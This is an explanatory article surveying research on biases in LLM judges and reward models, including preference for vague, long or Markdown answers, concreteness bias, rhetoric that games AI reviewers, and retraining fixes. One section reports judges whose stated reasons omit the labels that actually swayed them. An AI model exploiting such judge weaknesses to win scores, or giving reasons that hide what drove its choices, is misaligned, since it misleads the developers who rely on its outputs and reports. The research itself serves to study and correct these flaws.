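The test uses a second rewrite because a language model rarely changes only what the instruction asks for. Suppose vagueness doesn't affect a judge's scores but clean spelling adds 5 points, and the original answer has typos and scores 60. GPT-4o fixes the typos while making the answer vague, so the vague version scores 65, and vagueness appears to add 5 points. The specific version also has clean spelling, so it scores 65 too. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that vagueness doesn't affect this judge's scores.

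This works only if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, which Reber and colleagues state as an assumption. There are at least two reasons to doubt that assumption for vagueness.

The first is layout. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print in full, the question is how researchers have studied clarification questions, which a computer system asks when a request is unclear. The vague version is a bulleted list with labels such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", while the specific version is continuous prose. A judge who likes lists might choose the vague version for its layout rather than its vagueness.

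The second problem is accuracy. GPT-4o can make an answer vague just by removing details, but to make it specific again, it has to supply details that the vague version no longer contains, and it may get some of them wrong. A judge who notices the mistakes could choose the vague version for a good reason. A single printed example can't show how common either problem was.

The instructions change breadth as well as specificity, because the third step concentrates on a single aspect. The test therefore compares many shallow points with one deep one. The six-breakfasts answer about *Citizen Kane* is specific about several aspects of the scene, so it matches neither. If GPT-4o had made the specific version by this method, it might have spent the whole paragraph on how Emily's words carry over from one breakfast to the next. Someone who preferred the masterclass answer to that paragraph might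 just want to hear about more than one aspect of the scene. The experiment has no answer that is both broad and specific, although a good film essay is usually both.

### Skew rate and miscalibration rate

The researchers summarise the choices with two numbers. The skew rate is how often the judge prefers the version in which the feature has been exaggerated, here the vague one. The miscalibration rate is how often the judge's choice differs from that of the human majority on the same pair. For each pair *i*, let *j*ᵢ be 1 if the judge prefers the vague version and 0 otherwise, and let *h*ᵢ be the same for the human majority. With *n* pairs,

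skew rate = (*j*₁ + *j*₂ + … + *j*ₙ) / *n*

miscalibration rate = (|*j*₁ − *h*₁| + |*j*₂ − *h*₂| + … + |*j*ₙ − *h*ₙ|) / *n*

A reward model "prefers" the version to which it gives the higher score.

Here are ten invented pairs, where V means a choice of the vague version and S a choice of the specific one:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
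| Human majority | S | S | S | S | V | V | V | S | S | S |
| Judge A | V | V | V | V | V | V | S | S | S | S |
| Judge B | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | V | V | V |

Judge A chooses the vague version six times, so its skew rate is 60%, compared with 30% for people. It differs from the human majority on pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, so its miscalibration rate is 50%. Judge B has the same 30% skew rate as people, but it chooses the vague version on different pairs than they do. It differs from the human majority on pairs 5 to 10, so its miscalibration rate is 60%.

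Bharadwaj and colleagues use the human rate as the target for the skew rate, rather than zero, because people sometimes prefer the vague version. The ideal miscalibration rate is zero, and a judge who chose at random would average 50% whatever people preferred.

### What people, reward models and LLM judges chose

The experiment used 100 pairs for each feature. For vagueness, 78 of the questions were about natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and came from KIWI, a collection of instructions for writing about research. The researchers generated the other 22 on similar subjects. They chose scientific questions because these call for precise, detailed answers, so a preference for vague ones would be a clear fault. This choice is reasonable, but it means the test covers the kind of question where vagueness is hardest to defend.

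Four reward models scored the pairs. They were built on Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs. The three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to choose the better answer or declare a tie. Their prompt included no criteria and no warning about generic writing, unlike the prompt that Nayeem and colleagues used for film plots.

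Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for the other four features, but the vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those themselves. They knew the purpose of the experiment and could usually have guessed which version was meant to be worse, which may have biased them towards the specific version. A student who wanted a first overview of the field might have chosen the vague version more often.

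The researchers' verdicts were fairly consistent. The agreement rates they report imply that all three voted the same way on 56 of the 98 vagueness pairs with a clear majority. All three participants agreed on only 14 of 89 pairs for length and 19 of 85 for sycophancy. Three people choosing between two answers at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so the human majorities for length and sycophancy may be mostly noise, and it's hard to say that a model is wrong when it disagrees with them. The majorities for vagueness are the most consistent of the five, although they come from the researchers, who had the strongest expectations.

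The reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half, so they did no better than chance. An individual researcher's vote differed from the majority in about 14% of cases. That figure slightly understates disagreement among people because each vote also counts towards the majority, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap.

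A skew rate of 61% shows only a moderate preference for vagueness, since the reward models still chose the specific version in about two pairs out of five. With 100 pairs, the margin of error for a single model is about 10 points either way. The stronger finding is that people leaned towards the specific versions and the reward models did not. This disagreement is clearer for jargon. The reward models preferred the jargon-filled version in 47.5% of pairs, close to an even split, while people preferred it in only 20.9%. Miscalibration was again above 50%.

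Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They came closest to people on list formatting, where both chose the list very often and the miscalibration rate was 12.6%.

The larger LLM judges had similar trouble. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that these judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. The paper also singles out vagueness and sycophancy as features the judges especially overvalued. The LLM judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Self-preference is unlikely to explain the vagueness result, even for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o wrote both versions in every pair.

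A second analysis of the same pairs measured how much more of a feature one answer had than the other, then correlated that difference with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, a slight preference against the exaggerated features, and +0.36 for a reward model, a moderate preference for them. The gap was especially large for length, at −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the model. The averages combine five quite different features, so the 61% skew rate and the miscalibration above 50% are better evidence about vagueness.

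### Why vagueness might pay

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so the people who label training data penalise them less often. A reward model trained on those labels could learn that vague writing is safe. The film scholar who reviewed VideoLLaMA3 found that its generic comments were often correct and its more specific ones were mostly wrong, which fits this explanation.

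The other explanation is that judges mistake a broad answer for a thorough one. An answer that mentions data, methods, evaluation, applications and future challenges seems to cover the whole subject, even if it has only one empty sentence about each. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may treat length as a sign of comprehensiveness. In the vagueness test, the rewriting instruction asked for an overview that sounds comprehensive, so the vague answers were designed to give this impression.

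These explanations predict different results. If judges choose vague answers because they are hard to fault, specific answers should lose mainly when they contain errors, and a judge who could check every detail should stop preferring the vague ones. If judges reward coverage, a specific answer should win once it covers as many aspects as the vague one, whether or not anyone checks the details. The experiment didn't vary accuracy or coverage on its own, so its results can't distinguish between them.

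To look for causes, the researchers took 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data and checked how often each feature appeared in the answers that labelers had chosen and rejected. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could therefore have learned to favor lists, and perhaps jargon to a lesser degree, directly from the labels.

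The analysis gives no comparable support to either explanation of vagueness. The correlation between vagueness and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the experiment, where people leaned towards the specific version. If labelers had been judging vague answers leniently, those answers should have done better in the training data than in the experiment. Leniency could still exist for some kinds of question and disappear in the average. The analysis covers only the data used to train the four reward models, so it can't explain the choices of GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude.

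The training data fits an indirect explanation better, in which the reward models may have learned to favor lists and the vague versions may often have been lists, as the printed example is. This can hardly explain the whole result, because the reward models chose vague versions much less often than they chose lists in the separate formatting test (89.5%). Either many of the vague versions weren't lists, or the specific content often outweighed the formatting. Repeating the comparison with bullets and headings removed from both versions would help to separate these possibilities.

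### Retraining on counterexamples

A developer can try to train away the preference for vague answers, whatever its cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the training data in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it vague. They added each new pair to the data with the same winner as before, which gave the reward models many examples of a vague answer losing. They made 1,000 of these counterexamples for vagueness and between 500 and 1,000 for each of the other features, then trained the reward models further on each set and repeated the tests.

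The changes, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

| Feature | Change in skew rate | Change in miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −30 (−43 to −17) | −23 (−36 to −9) |
| Jargon | −26 (−39 to −13) | −17 (−31 to −3) |
| Length | −15 (−30 to −1) | −3 (−18 to +11) |
| Sycophancy | −8 (−23 to +7) | +4 (−11 to +19) |
| Structure | −10 (−20 to 0) | +5 (−5 to +15) |

The miscalibration rate for vagueness fell the most, by 22.8 points, from more than 50% to roughly 30%. The rates for structure and sycophancy rose slightly, from 12.6% to 17.3% and from 40.6% to 44.4%, but both rises are well within the margin of error, as is the small improvement for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rises to overcorrection. Before the retraining, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, so lowering both rates moved the models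 away from human choices. Counterexamples in which the exaggerated version always loses can only lower these rates, and can't teach a model when a list or an overview is the better answer.

The researchers also retrained the models on a combined set of counterexamples, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness. The skew rate for vagueness fell from about 61% to 38.5%, and its miscalibration rate fell by 17.9 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, dropped by about 0.9% on average, but they hardly changed when the models were retrained on the separate sets.

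So a thousand examples were enough to remove a large part of the disagreement with little apparent downside. What the models learned is less clear. The same kind of instruction produced the vague answers in both the retraining data and the test, so the models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's particular way of being vague. They may also have learned to mark down wide-ranging answers in general. A test on vague answers written by people, or by other models that weren't told to be vague, would be more convincing.

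Correcting one fault can also create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, where they used a reward model to train a small Llama model and subtracted points for long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as they intended, and multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training with the same reward model but no length penalty didn't have these effects.

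Tests on a fixed set of answers may not reveal such a shift to a developer. A model in training soon writes answers unlike those in the test set, and the reward model may overrate something in the new answers that was rare in the old ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on fixed answers cannot in general distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the fault elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They include RewardBench among the tests with this limitation. None of the 30 published works on such repairs that they surveyed reported the evidence needed to rule the problem out.

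The vagueness repair faces the same difficulty, since its published results come from fixed pairs and RewardBench. A reward model that no longer overrates vague prose might instead overrate confident but false details. In film analysis, this could be worse than overrating vague prose, because false details could mislead readers who haven't seen the film. To find out whether this happens, a developer would have to train a writing model against the repaired reward model and check the claims in its output.

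### Newer judges and longer texts

All of the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger models have replaced them. No published study appears to have repeated the vagueness test with judges from 2026 or with full-length essays. Three studies from 2026 come close in different ways, but their results don't all agree.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about legislation, also used GPT-4o as the judge, and it agreed with human evaluators on 88.3% of answers. Where they disagreed, GPT-4o frequently accepted generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense, while people marked them down. But it also rejected good answers for giving more detail than the official reference answer, at a reported rate of 10.8%. If that rate is a share of all answers, this error was much more common, since wrongly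 accepted answers of every kind made up less than 1% of the total. So when GPT-4o compares answers with a short reference answer, it can penalise specific answers more often than it accepts vague ones.

A judge might choose a vague answer because it doesn't detect the vagueness or because it detects it but gives it little weight. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from existing sources and had 21 LLM judges choose the better answer in each pair. In separate prompts, the judges picked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and correctness. The main comparison leaves out two judges whose verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. When two of the other 19 chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

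One pair consists of two answers to a question about home workouts. All 19 judges found the second answer more specific, but they split 11 to 8 on which was better overall. The 18 judges with consistent verdicts on insight all found the first answer more insightful. At least in this case, the judges all noticed the specific details but disagreed about how much weight to give them.

This suggests a repair that takes less work than retraining. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute verdicts and used reference labels to set each attribute's weight. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. A developer who wanted specificity to count for more could do the same with enough labels from readers who value it.

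The method depends on the judges assessing the attributes correctly, and they agreed less often about factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Giving specificity more weight would therefore reward false details along with true ones unless something else caught the errors. The pairs in *JudgeProfile* are also ordinary answers that differ in many ways, so the weights may reflect other features that tend to accompany specificity.

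The closest experiment with longer texts and newer judges used research papers. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 fully rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The models changed one aspect of the presentation at a time, in both directions, and were told to preserve the methods, results and scientific meaning. For scope, they wrote a broader version that presented the findings as widely as the evidence allowed and a narrower version that tied them to the settings tested. Five LLM judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed the papers.

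On average, the broader versions scored 0.136 points higher than the originals and the narrower ones scored 0.289 lower. Both are rewrites, so the difference of about 0.43 points between them should be largely free of general side effects of rewriting, as in the double rewriting of short answers. The effect is modest, given that telling the judges to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points. It also wasn't universal, since Claude Sonnet 5, under the standard prompt, gave slightly lower scores to the papers that Opus 4.8 had broadened.

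This is only indirect evidence about generic prose, because a paper with a broader framing still contains its methods and results, whereas the vague answers had lost their details. A higher score for the broader version may also be justified, since wider relevance can be a merit if the evidence supports it. Another result from the same experiment favors specific writing. Scores rose by 0.289 points when the rewriting models put more emphasis on the comparisons and patterns in a paper's results, and fell by 0.303 when they put less emphasis on the paper's comparative advantage. The difference of about 0.59 points is larger than the one for scope, so these judges responded more to prominent evidence than to broad framing.

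## Length, invented detail and other features that sway judges

Some judges make the opposite mistake and choose the worse of two answers because it seems more credible when it cites authorities, gives numbers or uses complex terminology. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) called this concreteness bias in *OffsetBias*. They ran several LLM judges on existing test pairs, looked for patterns in the wrong verdicts, and kept a pattern only if further examples of it also misled most of the judges.

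Their test has 14 pairs for concreteness, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. GPT-4o chose the better answer 92.9% of the time, GPT-3.5 60.7%, and PandaLM, a model trained specifically to judge, 14.3%. So even in 2024, the strongest judge showed only a slight bias. Fourteen pairs is also a very small sample, and the researchers picked or wrote them to be misleading.

### A larger test of specific-looking detail

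Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a larger test called JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases. For each bias, they took 500 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. To test for concreteness bias, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers, removing or weakening specific-looking details in the better one, adding some to the worse one, and changing as little else as possible. They kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the answer that people had chosen, which left 362 pairs. They made the 291 pairs for length bias the same way, shortening the better answer and lengthening the worse one.

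An example in the paper compares 0.9 with 0.11. The better answer is just that 0.9 is greater. The worse answer, that 0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90, adds decimal places and a difference.

The researchers measured how often the rewriting overturned a correct verdict:

bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that were right on the original pair and wrong on the rewritten pair / all verdicts that were right on the original pair

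Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, chose the better answer in about 287 of the 362 original concreteness pairs and switched to the worse one in about 5 of those (1.7%). Auto-J-13B, a small model trained to judge, chose the better answer in about 233 and switched in about 175 of those (75.1%).

| Judge | Type | Concreteness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | General model | 1.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 1.7% | 11.2% |
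| o4-mini | General model | 5.6% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General model | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 12.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General model | 15.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General model | 45.5% | 66.0% |
| Selene-1-Mini | Trained to judge | 25.9% | 23.9% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Trained to judge | 30.7% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-7B | Trained to judge | 68.6% | 51.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | Trained to judge | 75.1% | 73.8% |

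Among seven reward models, concreteness overturned between 7.8% and 38.2% of correct verdicts, and length between 12.5% and 38.2%. Concreteness bias is therefore a serious problem in some small and older judges and close to absent in the best general models, but length overturned more than a tenth of every judge's correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training a model to judge may teach it to rely on superficial features. That's possible, but the trained judges are small and several are built on old models, so the table can't separate the effect of training from the weakness of the underlying model.

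The rates for the strong judges probably overstate the bias, because any judge changes some verdicts when the wording changes. Over all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, which is far too lopsided for this instability to explain.

An automated search for biases also found fewer of them in stronger models. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a large model propose features that might mislead a judge, write them into the worse answer of each pair, and check whether the judge's error rate rose. The search found 48 features for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, 27 for the middle one and 19 for the largest. The criterion was lenient, since a feature counted if it raised the error rate at all.

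### A shot that does not exist

Concreteness bias seems to contradict the vagueness experiment, in which reward models and LLM judges chose vague answers too often. But a judge who doesn't check claims could easily have both faults. Consider another invented answer about the breakfast scene in *Citizen Kane*:

> At the last breakfast, Welles cuts to an overhead shot of the table and holds it for eleven seconds. Emily's wedding ring lies beside her cup. The arrangement of the table takes the place of conversation and shows that the marriage is over before either of them looks up.

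The film has no such shot. The last breakfast ends with the camera moving back from the silent couple. But the paragraph gives the invented shot an angle, a duration and an object, and ties them to an interpretation, so it looks like the result of close viewing. A reader who hasn't seen the film may find it more perceptive than the accurate six-breakfasts answer.

Suppose a judge gives one point for each aspect of the scene that an answer mentions and each detail that looks specific. A judge who checks the details scores aspects the same way, but gives a point for each true detail and subtracts one for each false detail.

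| Answer | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| General remarks on editing, music, acting, costume and lighting | 5 | 5 |
| The camera only, with three true details | 4 | 4 |
| The camera only, with no details | 1 | 1 |
| The camera only, with three invented details | 4 | −2 |

When the judge doesn't check claims, the five general remarks beat the three true details, as in the vagueness experiment. The three invented details also beat the accurate general remark about the camera, which is concreteness bias. The same scoring rule produces both results because the vagueness experiment compared broad answers with narrow ones, while JudgeBiasBench compared plain answers with worse ones that had extra detail.

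Checking stops the invented details from winning, but the five general remarks still beat the three true details. The limited evidence on individual judges fits this: Claude 3.7 Sonnet was rarely swayed by added detail in JudgeBiasBench, yet it was one of the three LLM judges that, as a group, overvalued vague answers. The two results are only loosely comparable because the pairs in JudgeBiasBench started with one answer that people preferred, so a bias showed up only if it outweighed a real difference in quality. The vagueness experiment compared two versions of one answer, where a mild preference could decide the result.

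According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), concreteness bias is harmful because judges overlook whether details are true, which encourages models to invent them. Newer judges do take accuracy into account when the subject is familiar. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues had judges score single answers to 50 general questions from 1 to 10, then score versions with an added fault. Factual errors lowered the average from 9.12 to 4.00 for GPT-4o, from 9.20 to 3.38 for GPT-5.1 and from 8.96 to 3.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A wrong or irrelevant reference to an authority lowered GPT-4o's average to 3.94, but extra wordiness lowered it only to 8.78.

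These drops are hard to reconcile with how Gao and colleagues selected the faulty answers, since they kept a version only if GPT-4o had scored it 9 or higher. The direction of the drops is still clear enough, and it's the opposite of what concreteness bias would produce. But these were common subjects, and a judge can't rely on its training in the same way when an essay is about an obscure film.

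Park and colleagues tested a closer case, in which the user asks for something like a summary but forgets to include the text. The good answer points out that the text is missing, and the bad one summarises a text that doesn't exist. GPT-4o chose the good answer in 50.0% of 26 comparisons, the same as guessing, and the open model Mixtral-8x7B did so in 3.8%. Both models often chose the invented answer even though the prompt showed that the text was missing. A judge of a film essay who has no access to the film can't check for invention this way.

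This fault got worse in Llama-3-8B after Park and colleagues trained it on 268,000 human preference judgements. The model chose the good answer in 34.6% of these comparisons, down from 61.5%. The same training raised its accuracy on concreteness from 53.6% to 92.9%. Both results are rough because there were so few test pairs, but they suggest that a judge can learn not to favour showy detail in ordinary answers and still reward a confident account of something the judge has never seen.

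### How much judges like length

Length is easier to measure than detail, and judges differ more in how they respond to it than the phrase "length bias" implies. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded a short answer without adding new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Since the content was meant to be the same, an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The measure is

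length preference = share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer − share in which it chose the shorter one

The score runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. A judge that chose the longer answer 35 times and the shorter one 13 times, with 2 ties, would score (35 − 13)/50 = +0.44.

That was the score of Llama 3.3-70B. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. With 50 pairs, Claude's score means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, so it may not have a real preference for brevity. The difference between Claude and either Llama or Gemini 2.5 Pro is much too large to be chance. The material has a flaw, however, because in 16 of the pairs the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every choice by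 actual length, so in those pairs the answer counted as longer was the original.

All five judges usually preferred a longer answer when the extra length was useful. In 25 further pairs, Soumik compared a thorough answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, and the judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

The kind of padding also matters. In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), the padded answers just repeated sentences, and a small Qwen judge preferred them in only 3 of 40 English comparisons. Repetition is easy to spot even for a weak model, but fluent generic prose tends to consist of elaboration that adds no facts, which is harder to spot.

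### What the remedies changed

Soumik then tried three ways of making the judges fairer, both separately and combined. The first was to ask twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and declare a tie if the verdicts differed. The second was to give the judge a rubric with five criteria, and the third was to make it reason step by step before deciding. To see whether these methods helped, Soumik compared the verdicts with human votes on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

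Reversing the order raised agreement by between 0.7 and 4.7 percentage points. The rubric alone changed it by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The other two remedies had these results, shown with their effect on length preference:

| Judge | Agreement: plain prompt | Agreement: step by step | Agreement: combined | Length: plain prompt | Length: step by step | Length: combined |
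|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The combined method clearly helped Claude, by 11.5 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 7.5. It probably helped Llama and made no measurable difference to the other two. But it strengthened four of the five judges' preference for longer answers, including the two that had started close to neutral. More careful instructions brought the judges closer to the human votes but did not remove their bias toward length.

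One possible reason is that surface features also predict many of the human votes in MT-Bench, as Chen and colleagues found, so a judge can agree with those votes more often without reading more critically. Step-by-step reasoning helped on a test with clearer right answers, made up of 200 pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. It raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, and GPT-4o's and Llama's by 3 to 4 points. Reversing the order lowered every judge's accuracy on those pairs, by up to 11 points, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties.

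The strongest bias Soumik found was for formatting. The judges compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people, one of them Soumik, chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.49 for Claude.

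Formatting may explain some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in the vagueness experiment if many of the vague answers were lists. GPT-4o, another judge in that experiment, showed little preference for Markdown, so something else probably explains why it chose vague answers. The effect of formatting may be smaller for essays. The preference for Markdown ranged from −0.45 (GPT-4o) to +0.40 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on creative writing, and from +0.40 to +1.00 on factual questions. Each figure is based on only 20 comparisons, and a film analysis falls somewhere between creative writing and a factual answer.

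Retraining a judge can do more than changing its prompt. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which the worse answer had the misleading feature, and its overall bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those examples lowered it only to 20.7%. However, the retrained judge was right more often about the rewritten pairs (77.4%) than about the originals (72.1%). A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. The rewritten pairs may have been easier because Gemini 2.5 Pro had filtered them, but the judge may also have learned to treat numbers, length or a confident tone as signs of a bad answer.

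JudgeBiasBench can't rule this out, because the added detail always belongs to the worse answer. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their training data, which has the same design, introduces a bias in the opposite direction. In film analysis, a judge that had learned to penalize figures and technical terms would mark down the six-breakfasts answer for the details that make it worth reading.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

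Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether a judge's explanations reveal what changed its verdict. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. After each pair they added labels, such as a statement that the first text dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. Then they swapped the labels and asked again. The texts stayed the same, so a judge that relied only on quality would have kept its verdicts.

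This is how often each judge chose the first text, when it had the first label in each row and then when the labels were swapped:

| Texts | Labels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2025 or 1950 | 72%, then 42% | 58%, then 42% |
| Stories | 2025 or 1950 | 77%, then 61% | 77%, then 73% |
| Answers | Human or language model | 45%, then 41% | 56%, then 50% |
| Stories | Human or language model | 78%, then 62% | 83%, then 61% |

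Labelling the author of an answer as an expert instead of unknown shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. The smallest differences, of three or four pairs in a hundred, may only reflect how sensitive the judges are to any change in the prompt, but the large ones are hard to explain that way. It's reasonable to distrust a scientific explanation because it dates from 1950, but that is hardly a reason to distrust a short story.

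The judges also had to give a brief reason for each choice. According to the paper's results, none of these reasons mentioned a label, though its abstract says only that mentions were rare. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness. The format may partly explain this, because the judges gave their choice before their reason. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason that follows the verdict can't have contributed to it. But the prompt disclosed the labels, and an honest account of the verdicts would sometimes have mentioned them.

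A judge's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of why it chose as it did. A judge that praises an essay's "close attention to the camera" may have responded to that attention, or to the essay's length, its formatting or the mere presence of a camera term, and it could write the same comment about the invented overhead shot. The reasons can still be useful as claims about the essay. If a judge objects that the last breakfast has no overhead shot, a person can check the objection against the film, regardless of what caused the verdict.

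### Traces inside the model

With an open model, researchers can also examine the judge's internal processing before it gives a verdict. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of three mid-sized open judges on plain answers and on the same answers with a misleading cue, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful.

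Each kind of cue shifted the hidden states in its own consistent direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers could barely tell two kinds of cue apart at layer 5, but could do so clearly at layer 15 and more clearly at layer 25. The bias takes shape as the judge processes the text, before it writes its score, and becomes more distinct in the deeper layers.

To test whether these directions affect the score, Xu and colleagues changed the hidden state at a single layer:

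new hidden state = old hidden state + *α* × direction of the bias

A positive *α* made the judge score a plain answer as if it carried the cue, and a negative *α* made it score an answer with the cue almost as if it were plain. Pushing equally hard in a random direction had less than a tenth of the effect. The directions therefore affect the scores and are not just a by-product of biased scoring, although Xu and colleagues point out that other mechanisms may also contribute to the bias when the judge runs normally.

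Seven judges also scored answers in the ordinary way, from 1 to 10. Unfavorable cues lowered the average by 0.36 to 0.94 points, while favorable ones raised it by at most 0.24. One cue, a plausible academic citation added to the answer, came close to concreteness, which the study didn't test. Over nine sets of questions, the citation raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by only about 0.02 points on average. A bare statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised them by almost 0.8. Impressive-looking detail can thus sway even a small judge less than an unsupported assurance that the answer is good.

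Unfair scores were also easier to predict from the judge's hidden states than from the text. Given a pair of answers, one that the judge would mark down because of a cue and one that it would score fairly, a simple predictor based on the hidden states identified which was which 82% of the time, on types of question it had not seen before. A language model that read only the text did so about 63% of the time. A developer who runs an open judge could use such a predictor to flag suspect scores for human review, but most users of commercial judges can see only the verdict and the stated reasons.

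## Stories rated by readers and by a language model

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested how far an LLM judge and ordinary readers differ on 200 unaltered short stories, half written by people and half by AI models. Neither of the two film benchmarks compared its LLM judge with human graders. The study didn't measure how generic the stories were, and its results come from fiction, so they may not carry over to film essays.

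The human stories are a random sample from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote from short premises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 stories, from 100 other premises in the same collection. Their stories had to be 200 to 500 words long.

The readers were 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people outside universities. Of these, 91% were native speakers of Italian. They read one story at a time, in English or Italian, and rated it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on 11 dimensions. Each story got about 2.2 ratings on average.

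The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model. It scored each of the same dimensions with a separate prompt, because early tests suggested that scoring them together blurred the distinctions between them. The researchers repeated the whole process three times. They did not tell the readers or the judge who had written each story.

### Small differences for readers, perfect scores from the judge

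| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
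| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

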